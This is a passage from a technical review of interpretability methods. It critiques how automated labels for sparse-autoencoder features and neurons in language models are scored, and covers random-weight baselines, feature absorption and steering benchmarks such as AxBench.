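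None of this protects against the "wait" detector. On the easy passages from the worked example, its AUROC is 0.94, so its clarity would be 0.88. On the hard passages, the feature is active on all the negatives and none of the positives, so its AUROC is 0, but the absolute value in the formula makes its clarity 1. The absolute value makes sense for neurons that encode a concept by lowering their activation, but anyone who uses this formula with hard negatives should remove it.

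Puri and colleagues compared four sources of labels for SAE features in Gemma-2-2B. Neuronpedia is a public website that hosts features and their labels.

| Source of the label | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activating texts, with Puri and colleagues' prompts | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| A word-frequency statistic | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
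| Tokens that the feature promotes | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

The third row is the most informative. Its labels come from TF-IDF, a statistic that picks out words that are common in a set of texts and rare elsewhere, regardless of meaning. They matched Neuronpedia's labels on clarity and faithfulness, scored higher on responsiveness, and scored lower only on purity. Scores at this level are therefore weak evidence that a label captures anything beyond characteristic words.

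Faithfulness was low for all four. It was about 0.01 for ordinary neurons in the same model. A label can correctly describe what activates a feature and still have low faithfulness, because the feature may have little effect by itself or may affect something other than what it responds to.

### Labels from the output side

If a feature's effect differs from what activates it, a label written from activating texts will miss the effect. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the explainer evidence about features' effects. One method uses the logit lens to list the tokens that the feature's direction promotes. The other raises the feature's value on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most.

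One example is a feature that activates on sentences about business competition and promotes words about war. It probably helps produce phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", but a description of only what activates it or only what it promotes would miss this.

Each label gets two scores. For the input score, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the label passes if the first five have the higher average activation. For the output score, a judge reads three sets of steered text, one from the feature in question and two from random features, and must pick the set that matches the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

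For SAE features in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, labels based on activating texts passed the input test about 57% of the time and the output test 49% of the time. On the output test, labels based on the logit lens passed 56.5% of the time, and labels based on raising the feature's activation passed 54.9% of the time. Giving the explainer activating texts together with either kind of output evidence raised the input score to 67%. This improvement in predicting inputs is a good reason to use output evidence routinely.

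The input test is easy to pass, though, because it takes the highest value in each sentence and counts any difference between the averages as a pass. If one of five sentences about hesitation contains "wait" and the neutral ones do not, the "wait" detector passes as a hesitation feature.

The output methods also found inputs that activated some "dead" features, which had shown no activity on Neuronpedia's data. Of the dead features in the residual stream, 62% became active on at least one prompt built from their promoted tokens or output-based labels. Most of the successful prompts contained only a start-of-text marker and a single token. A label based on activating texts is therefore limited by the corpus, which contained no such texts for these features.

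### Stating whether a label means a word or a concept

Labels are also often vague. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of GPT-4's labels, and asked whether a label such as "pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only pizza ingredients. They suggested a more formal language for labels.

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces a structured language for feature labels. A *symbol* matches an exact string, so "symbol: wait" matches only "wait". A *lexeme* matches all grammatical forms of a word, so "lexeme: wait" also matches "waited" and "waiting". A *field* matches a category of meaning, so "field: hesitation" also matches "hold on". A label can also restrict a pattern to a context, such as politics. The explainer must therefore choose whether to describe a feature as matching particular words or a broader meaning.

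The formal labels did about as well as standard ones on clarity, detection, responsiveness and faithfulness. They were also more consistent and shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 55 and 139 for two standard methods. When the explainer was given different samples of a feature's activating texts, it produced the same formal label 34% of the time, against 12% and 0% for the standard methods.

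Boggust and colleagues also asked 24 AI experts to read a label and write three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that shouldn't. The formal labels helped people separate the two at least as well for 9 of the 12 features. Random sampling leaves out near misses like these. But the language still lets the explainer choose the wrong category, such as "field: hesitation" for the "wait" detector, and scores based on random negatives would still reward that label.

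Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, used the model's weights instead. They studied transcoders, sparse networks that imitate a whole feed-forward block. For each feature, they found the tokens with the strongest connections to it, either directly or through earlier features. They then ran the model and kept only the tokens that activated the feature. The method needs neither an explainer nor a corpus.

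The method produced labels for 59% of features in GPT-2 small, 33% in Gemma-2-2B and 25% in Llama-3.2-1B. These labels matched or beat ordinary ones on clarity and responsiveness but had lower purity. Where the method failed because a feature depended on context, ordinary labels also did badly. A dictionary's high average label score may therefore come largely from its word detectors and provide little evidence about its more abstract features.

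For features that depend on context, Golimblevskaia and colleagues traced which earlier tokens contributed to the activation and which output tokens the feature helped produce. One feature activates on "on" and certain verbs but mainly contributes to phrases like "the basis of" and "based on". Faithfulness stayed low for every method, including the new ones. The researchers suggest that a model has enough redundancy that steering one transcoder feature rarely changes much.

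### Training the explainer on activations

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a feature's activations to train the model that labels it. This explainer receives the feature's direction rather than texts, and writes several candidate labels. Another model writes texts from each candidate, and the candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on those texts. Training then makes the explainer more likely to produce high-scoring labels and less likely to produce labels that are plausible but score low.

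The table gives results for one layer of Gemma-2-9B and one of Gemma-2-27B. Each cell lists the generation score (how well texts written from the label activate the feature), then the input and output scores of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, all in percent.

| Labels | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neuronpedia's default | 21.0 / 62.7 / 62.7 | 16.2 / 38.3 / 33.0 |
| Written by GPT-5 | 38.9 / 77.0 / 63.3 | 18.6 / 46.7 / 40.0 |
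| SAEExplainer | 46.1 / 77.3 / 71.0 | 26.6 / 51.0 / 38.3 |

The gains over Neuronpedia's default labels are large, particularly on generation. But in the chosen layer of Gemma-2-27B, the output scores are barely above the 33.3% a judge would get by guessing, so better labels for what activates a feature gave little insight into its effects there.

The training signal also cannot distinguish the labels "hesitation" and "the word 'wait'" for a "wait" detector. Only the highest activation across three texts counts. If 90% of texts about hesitation contain "wait", at least one of the three will contain it 99.9% of the time, so the two labels would get practically the same reward. Adding the highest activation on near misses as a penalty would be a natural fix.

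### How much a score depends on the draw

A researcher who picks features by their label scores needs those scores to be repeatable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored about 250 features per experiment while changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They measured reliability as the share of score variation that comes from lasting differences between features, where 1 is ideal and anything below 0.5 is poor.

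For detection on the small model Pythia-160M, reliability was 0.82 when only the wording of the label changed. It fell to 0.18 with a new random draw of activating passages and to 0.15 with a different corpus. Fuzzing, which agreed best with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' study, had a reliability of only 0.24 even when just the wording changed. Average scores did not reveal this unreliability because they changed little from corpus to corpus. The ten features with the best simulation scores on one general web corpus overlapped less than chance would predict with the ten best on another.

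Some of this instability may come from the small corpora. Each had 320,000 tokens, about a thirtieth of what Paulo and colleagues used, so few passages would have activated a rare feature. Even so, a single high score is a poor reason to single out a feature. Heap and colleagues also found similar label scores for trained networks and networks with random weights, which is a separate reason for caution.

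### Coffee, coffins and cups of poison

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* looks at individual labels in Llama 3.1 8B. One feature in layer 29 is labeled "references to coffee", but it activates on the token "coff", and therefore also on "coffin". The researchers gave the model an unfinished sentence about five people at a funeral who "lowered the". The model normally continued with a coffin, but when they steered strongly against the feature, it wrote about a casket. The steering effect matched the feature's activations and contradicted its label.

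Another feature, labelled as detecting drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", is not active on the word "coffee" alone. It is active after "cup of" and "drank", including in "cup of poison". The explainer seems to have described what usually follows these words instead of the words themselves. A third label mentions "exposure to hazards or influential experiences", but the feature is also active on "exposure" in the photographic sense. A feature labelled as being about climate change is active on 97% of all tokens.

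Features with nearly the same label can also behave differently. The researchers compared five coffee features in layer 18 and wrote ten terms to fit each label. If the labels described real differences, each feature should have responded to its own terms more than the other four did. Two of the five did so, and one would be expected by chance. Three features in different layers share the label "references to coffee" but differ in both their activations and their steering effects.

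In one case, a feature's label poorly matched the effect of steering at moderate strength. Without steering, the model named baseball as its favourite sport. Raising a tennis feature changed the answer to soccer, and the model wrote about tennis only at twice that strength.

Other labels in the same study held up well. A coffee feature in layer 18 was active on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese, and steering with it changed the favourite drink in the model's output from a margarita to coffee. A feature for regret and sadness was active on "grief", "sorrow" and "mourning", and made the model answer cheerful prompts with melancholy stories. The researchers chose all these cases as illustrations, so the study gives no estimate of how often labels fail. It does show that a plausible label can be wrong, and that one well-chosen sentence can be enough to reveal the error.

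### The case for labels

Without automated labels, most features would have no description. Paulo and colleagues estimate that their pipeline can label a million features for $200, and they found its labels similar in quality to human ones. A researcher who wants to study hesitation can search the labels in seconds and find twenty candidate features, which is a far better starting point than 65,000 index numbers.

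A label is also a claim that other people can check. Huang and colleagues could measure error rates because a label like "days of the week" implies something definite about "Thursday". *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* cites Anthropic researchers who treat automated labels as hypotheses about what features represent, which seems right.

By Paulo and colleagues' figures, using detection to check the labels of a million features would cost almost $6,000, about 30 times the price of the labels themselves. But only the few features that appear in a paper's conclusions need hard tests. To test a "hesitation" label, for example, a language model can write 50 hesitations without the word "wait" and 50 sentences about people waiting for buses, and a person can read all 100 in a quarter of an hour. Some newer systems for describing neurons use agents that run their own experiments, and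 these agents could write such passages before they choose a label.

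## Random baselines and the choice of unit

Hand-written passages can expose a bad label, but only one label at a time. A random baseline tests the score itself. The researcher repeats the whole analysis on a model or dictionary whose key parts are random, and compares the new score with the original. If the new score is about as high, a high score does not show that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

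Suppose 80% of the features from a trained model get a high label score, and so do 75% of the features from a model with random weights. For someone who starts with even odds on whether a feature reflects learning, a high score should raise the probability from 50% to 80/(80+75), or about 52%. The trained model's features may still reflect learning, but a high score is very weak evidence that they do.

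*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) compares the problem to a 2009 neuroscience demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran the standard analysis of the time. The analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict emotional situations, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. The same mistake can happen with a dictionary of 65,536 features. Even if none of them is related to deception, about 66 will pass a test that lets through one in a thousand by chance.

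### Features in models that learned nothing

Heap and colleagues ran this check on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

| Version | What is different |
| --- | --- |
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Every weight matrix is noise with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix |
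| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | The same, but the vectors that stand for tokens at the input and output stay as trained |
| Step 0 | The model as it was before any training |
| Control | The weights stay as trained, but every occurrence of a token gets a fresh random vector |

They trained SAEs on the residual stream of each version, with 32 features active per token, and sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels and scored them, mainly by fuzzing.

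The trained and randomised versions of the largest model had overlapping scores, while the control scored near chance. Reconstruction measures showed broadly the same pattern. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text made little difference.

The control is the most informative of the five. Its weights contain everything the model learned, yet its label scores collapse because the same word gets a different vector each time it occurs. The re-randomised versions have nothing learned in their layers, but each word keeps its own vector. A high label score therefore seems to require little more than a consistent vector for each word.

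A toy model from the same paper shows how word identity can survive a random layer. Suppose an activation has the form $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{D}\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is a long list of mostly zero values, the columns of $\mathbf{D}$ are the directions that go with them, and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a random matrix $\mathbf{W}$ gives

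$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} = (\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D})\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{W}\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}.$$

The list $\mathbf{z}$ is unchanged and only the directions are different, so an SAE can learn the new directions. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a small random network with such a step, SAEs could describe the outputs with fewer active features than the inputs. The researchers leave open whether random networks mostly preserve sparse structure or add to it.

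Some labels from these random models sound abstract. In layer 20 of a model with random weights throughout, one feature's strongest examples are all on "Stark", as in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its label describes nouns for individuals or entities that have authority over something. In another random model, a feature active on "small" has a label about adjectives describing size. The second label is more accurate than the first, but both describe a general concept when the feature detects a single word.

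#### Where random models do worse

Bricken and colleagues, by contrast, found that label scores separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and Heap and colleagues also saw relatively low scores for the randomised versions of their smallest models. They speculate that larger dictionaries have more specific features, which are easier to label. However, much smaller dictionaries on their one-billion-parameter model got similar label scores, so dictionary size is probably not the whole explanation.

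Heap and colleagues report that Karvonen and colleagues (2024), who studied chess models, found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that a rare word often stands for a rare concept, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare. The scoring may also matter, because researchers can compare chess features with known facts about the board, such as whether there is a knight on f3. Twenty moves into a game, the latest move alone seldom reveals that, so a single-token detector should score badly. If so, random models would do well mainly on tests that a single-token detector can pass.

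Token entropy was the only measure that clearly separated the trained models from the randomised ones, rising with depth only in the trained models. When features were plotted individually, those active on more kinds of token had worse label scores in the randomised models. The trained model also had features with both high entropy and high label scores. These are better candidates for concepts than features with a high label score alone.

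### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues first checked whether SAEs find the right features in data whose true features they already knew. They then randomised parts of the SAE rather than the language model.

They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added about 20 of them together to make each synthetic activation. The most common features appeared in 6% of activations and the rarest in about three per million. The setup favored the SAEs, which had exactly 3,200 features and the correct number active at a time. A true feature counts as recovered if some SAE feature points in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

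| SAE type | Variance explained | True features recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | 71% | 7% to 9% |
| TopK | 71% | 43% |

When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200) but still explained about 67% of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the true features.

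The 7% to 9% of features that were recovered were almost all among the most common. With the frequencies used here, the most common 7% to 9% of features account for about 50% to 59% of all feature activity. But this helps little when looking for deception or concealment, which are presumably rare in ordinary text.

The synthetic data also have more active features per dimension than real activations, judging by the main SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on a language model. The synthetic data have one for every 5 dimensions, and those SAEs have one for every 14. The researchers argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, since real features are correlated. They may be right, but having fewer active features per dimension would make the test easier.

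#### Which baseline gives which figure

For the tests on a real model, Korznikov and colleagues mainly used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features of which 160 are active at a time. They built three versions that restrict either the decoder (the feature directions) or the encoder (which determines when each feature is active):

- The **Frozen Decoder** keeps random directions throughout training. The encoder learns as usual.
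- The **Soft-Frozen Decoder** starts with random directions and lets each one move, as long as its cosine similarity with its starting point stays at 0.8 or above.
- The **Frozen Encoder** keeps random encoder weights. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

The paper's abstract reports the best baseline for each measure. On labels, the Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.87 (0.88 in the main text) against 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. On probing, which means predicting a concept such as sentiment from the single best feature, the Frozen Decoder scored 0.69 against 0.72. On causal editing, the Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.73 against 0.72. No single baseline does this well on everything:

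| Measure | Fully trained | Frozen Decoder | Soft-Frozen Decoder | Frozen Encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, which is a bit too strong. Across three model layers and two SAE types, with three training runs each, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. Still, many of the gaps are small, and a probing score of 0.72 is weak evidence of a learned feature when random directions score 0.69.

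The editing results are harder to interpret. The score averages whether an edit changes the intended fact and whether it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. In two of the three layers tested, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, and a frozen dictionary that explained none of the variance and probed at chance scored 0.485. The comparison is therefore informative only in layer 12, where the Frozen Decoder does clearly worse than the trained SAE.

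The label comparison has a different weakness. A label score depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. In both decoder baselines the encoder trains freely, so a feature can learn to detect something sensible while adding a random direction to the reconstruction. The Frozen Encoder is the fairer baseline for labels. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, though that is still a lot for random weights. One of these features had a label that was roughly "words for kindness and positive traits".

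#### How far a "random" direction can turn

The Soft-Frozen Decoder supplies two of the three headline figures, so it matters how random its directions are. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees. If $\mathbf{d}_0$ is the random starting direction, the final direction can be

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{d}_0 + 0.6\,\mathbf{u},$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is any direction perpendicular to $\mathbf{d}_0$. In the 2,304 dimensions of these activations, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any concept the model might represent. Training can therefore choose $\mathbf{u}$ to be almost exactly the concept's direction, and the feature ends up with a cosine of about 0.6 to the concept. Every feature in the dictionary has this freedom.

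Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of the 73,728 directions being able to come within a cosine of 0.8 of a given concept is below $10^{-315}$. The calculation is sound, but it doesn't rule out 0.6, and a turn of 37 degrees is hard to describe as "vanishingly small". They also tried tighter limits, which can be set beside the results for directions that cannot turn at all:

| Largest turn allowed | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
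| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any (fully trained) | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 37° (cosine 0.80) | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 26° (cosine 0.90) | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 18° (cosine 0.95) | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| None (Frozen Decoder) | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

(The last row uses starting directions spread evenly over the space, as in the rows above it. The Frozen Decoder in the earlier table starts from directions that follow the spread of real activations.)

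Probing hardly depends on the limit on how far the directions can turn, which makes sense because it uses only the encoder. Editing still works well with a limit of 18 degrees, but its score falls most of the way to 0.5 when the directions cannot turn. Much of the editing performance therefore seems to come from a small turn, so the result is weaker evidence that random directions suffice than the label "random baseline" would lead a reader to expect.

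Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new kind of SAE and reporting the gap between them and the SAE on each measure, rather than a single pass or fail. For claims about one feature, comparing against a random direction takes less compute, but the direction should be sampled to match how the model's activations vary. Activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so a direction drawn uniformly from the whole space is usually too easy to beat.

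### Splitting, absorption and dictionary size

A feature that beats every random baseline can still be an awkward unit to make claims about, because the SAE could have divided the activations differently.

In feature splitting, a single feature in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three, one mainly for digits, one mainly for letters, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. A feature for doubt could similarly split into doubt in proofs and doubt in conversation. Each would fail a test of coverage for doubt in general, although the two together would pass.

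Feature absorption is harder to spot. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2025) describes a feature that activates on words starting with S but not on "short". The dictionary's separate feature for "short" encodes the first-letter information instead.

The sparsity penalty rewards this. Let $\mathbf{u}$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $\mathbf{v}$ the direction for "short", perpendicular and each of length 1, and suppose the activation on "short" is $\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}$. Both of these codes rebuild it perfectly:

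| Code | Active features | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate features for $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, each with value 1 | 2 | $2\lambda$ |
| One feature along $(\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v})/\sqrt{2}$, with value $\sqrt{2}$ | 1 | $1.41\lambda$ |

The second code is cheaper, so training favours a "starts with S" feature with a hole in it.

Absorption complicates the paraphrase tests of Ma and colleagues. Suppose a doubt feature does not activate on "hold on". The model may lack a general representation of doubt, or it may have one that a "hold on" feature absorbed. A researcher can check by projecting the model's activation on "hold on" onto the doubt feature's direction, without using the encoder. If the projection is as large as it is for other expressions of doubt, the model probably does represent doubt in "hold on" and the dictionary failed to capture it.

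Leask and colleagues (2025) generalized the problem in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some could replace features the smaller dictionary already had, while others added information it had missed, which showed that the smaller dictionary was incomplete. They also trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first and found that many of those directions could be broken down further. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Larger dictionaries are therefore more complete, but their features are still not elementary.

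Anyone who claims that a model "has a feature for deception" should name the dictionary the feature came from. The claim is more credible if the feature, or a group of features with the same function, also appears in dictionaries of other sizes.

### The case for neurons

The model fixes which neurons exist, so two researchers who study the same model study the same units. The usual objection to using neurons as units is that many of them respond to unrelated things, but in late 2026 several researchers argued that this objection is much weaker than the field had assumed.

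In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence from vision models. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find one of the circuits behind the original argument for superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He now thinks that nothing later in the network uses that combination. A neuron's value can be positive or negative, and he calls each sign a "pole". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He warns that these numbers depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as "one thing".

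In one of Cammarata's examples, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this kind of growth recursive generalization. By the end, no single string explains the neuron, but a short list of strings might. To test whether it detects the idea, one could check whether it activates on passages that contain none of those strings, such as a description of someone building their own shelves.

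*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. For each neuron, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and grouped its activations by these roles. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them.

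None of the four main results requires a neuron to represent anything more abstract than a word:

| Test | Result | How a word detector could pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero | Loss rises by 2.9% | The test concerns the size of activations and not their meaning |
| Use the description to predict whether the neuron is active in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text | Random text rarely contains the word in another sense |
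| Replace the neuron's strong activations with values predicted from the description | Recovers 73% of the restorable damage from removing the neuron | The word marks the right tokens in ordinary text |
| Write text that activates the neuron | Stronger activations than anything in 10 billion tokens | The text can use the word in its most effective setting |

The simulation test is the most demanding of these, because it scores a description by whether the predicted values can replace the neuron's actual activations in the model. A vague description would put values on the wrong tokens, though "hesitation" could still score well as a description of a neuron that detects the word "wait" in text where the two coincide.

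Tigges and colleagues also use random directions as baselines when they analyze neurons' roles. This is the right control for the claim that neurons are special, since a random direction might also appear to have only a few roles. But it doesn't rule out surface cues, because a detector for a single word should also appear to have a much more clearly defined role than a random direction.

This mostly limits what others may conclude. Tigges and colleagues set out to show that neurons are predictable, and a neuron accurately described as "the word 'wait'" supports their case as well as any other. Anyone who cites the 95% as evidence for a deception neuron would still need to test the neuron on hard passages.

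### Replies from other researchers

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a critical forum post, asked which documents Goodfire had used and proposed harder ones, including attempts to get around a model's safeguards, patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt, and strings of random words. Random words would be an easy test for surface cues. A "wait" detector should stay active when "wait" appears in gibberish, but a feature for reconsidering an argument should not, because there is no argument to reconsider.

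inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took up the sparsity result. The post reports how many neurons 23 open models need per token if the loss may rise by at most 2.9%. The share fell as models grew, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. The number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many. A complete explanation of one prediction therefore gets longer as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to describe. Goodfire's figure also leaves out an expert that is active on every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule instead of 7.8%.

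The same post found that routers can make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends mostly numbers to one expert, a neuron in that expert will respond mostly to numbers, whatever its weights. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method, rather than the router, sorted the same tokens. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting. inneratom-ai had not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where routing depends much less on which token is being routed.

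Other work supports using neurons as units for different reasons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse as SAE features, and used them to trace the circuits behind a model's outputs. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to compress many features into the residual stream but not into the neurons, partly because compressing everywhere would create too much interference. If that is right, clean neurons would not make SAEs redundant, because most of the features discussed so far are directions in the residual stream, where features may still need to be separated.

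Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe units by what they add to the output as well as by what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is involved in two unrelated facts, the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the token "John", though its inputs look like a mixture of computer security and the Bible. Its automated description does not mention "John". The word is the right level of description for this neuron, and a label such as "authorship" or "hacking" would be wrong. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

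*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also compares neurons with keyword search, a comparison that most of this literature lacks. Neurons chosen without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than trained classifiers. Keyword search uses only surface cues, so beating it is evidence that the neurons respond to more than the keywords on the list. The evidence would be stronger if the list included every word that activates the neurons, since a neuron that responds to fifty words can beat a search for five.

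## What steering shows about a feature

Even a feature that beats keyword search may have no effect on what the model writes. Steering is the most common way to look for an effect. The usual edit is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\, m_i\, \mathbf{v}_i,$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ scaled to length 1, $m_i$ is a scale such as the feature's highest value on some body of text, and $\alpha$ is a strength that the researcher chooses. The later layers then work from $\mathbf{x}'$ instead of $\mathbf{x}$.

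If steering along a direction changes the text, the direction can causally affect the output, because the runs with and without steering are otherwise identical. But the model may not normally use that direction, steering by the same amount in a random direction might have changed the text as much, and the only change may be that a few words became more frequent.

Steering leaves it unclear whether a model normally uses a feature, partly because the pushes are so large. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) tested a push that lengthened the activations of the small model Qwen3-1.7B by 57% on average and turned them by about 50 degrees. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a model's assistant persona, still prefers steering to ablation, because removing one of several features that carry the same behaviour understates its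 role, while adding to one shows its effect clearly. This is a good reason to steer as well as ablate, but a direction that the model never uses in ordinary runs can also pass a steering test, as the diagonal direction for doubt did.

### Detecting a word and producing one

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which mainly reflect patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which mainly push the model towards certain tokens. For each feature, the paper uses the logit lens to list the 20 tokens that the feature's direction promotes most, then scores the feature twice against that list.

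The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that appear on the list. For the output score, they give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and steer very hard. Then they find the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions. If $p$ is its probability, $r$ its rank and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, the output score is the amount by which steering raises

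$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p.$$

Gemma 2, the model family they studied, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. The bracketed term is therefore very close to 1 unless the token ranks in the thousands, so the score is close to the probability of a single promoted token.

Two of their examples continue the opening "She saw a":

| | "Primary" feature, layer 8 | "Hair" feature, layer 22 |
| --- | --- | --- |
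| Input score | 0.82 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.81 |
| Moderate steering | "teacher who was responsible for teaching her son" | "girl in the crowd, her hair a mess" |
| Strong steering | Repeats "school" | Repeats "hair" |

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of two models and found that few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers, and output scores were high in the last third. Both were low in the middle layers.

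The scores measure something narrower than the roles' names suggest. A feature gets a high input score when it promotes the same tokens it activates on. A feature that detected doubt in any wording would not activate on a fixed set of tokens, so it would score low, even though all it does is detect something in the input. Ma and colleagues thought single features for reasoning, if they exist, were most likely to be in the middle layers.

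The output score has the same limitation and a more serious one. Arad and colleagues mark moderate steering of the "primary" feature as having no effect. But the sentence changed from describing a woman dressed in black at a lower strength to mentioning a teacher, which a "primary" feature could reasonably add. One sentence is weak evidence, but a score based only on listed tokens would always miss this kind of effect.

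More seriously, a purely lexical effect can earn a high score. A "wait" feature that makes "wait" the most likely next word after "In my experience," gets a nearly perfect score even if it has nothing to do with rethinking. Generation success, the broader measure in the same paper, has the same weakness because it counts how often the promoted tokens appear in the steered text.

A few features scored high on both. Steering with one whose top promoted token is "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly, and steering with one for "long" produced "term". The model seems to continue as if it had just read the feature's word, as one would expect if the feature detects that word and later layers use its output to complete common phrases.

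### What selecting features adds on AxBench

AxBench (Wu et al., 2025) is a benchmark for comparing steering methods. The model receives an ordinary instruction, such as to write a poem, while the experimenter steers it towards a concept. A judge model rates the output from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero makes the score zero.

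SAEs did badly on it at first. Arad and colleagues argued that this was partly because the benchmark chose features by their labels, and they reran the test on Gemma-2-9B using only features with an output score of at least 0.1:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAE, as first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with selection | 0.546 | 0.470 |
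| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper describes the improvement at layer 20, from 0.191 to 0.546, as nearly threefold. But part of that gain appeared when the test was rerun without selection, and the paper attributes that part to different instructions or an unstable judge. Compared with the unselected rerun, selection raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. The average with selection covers only the concepts whose features passed, while the figures for LoRA and prompting cover every concept. Selection clearly helps, but the table doesn't show that SAEs match LoRA on the same concepts.

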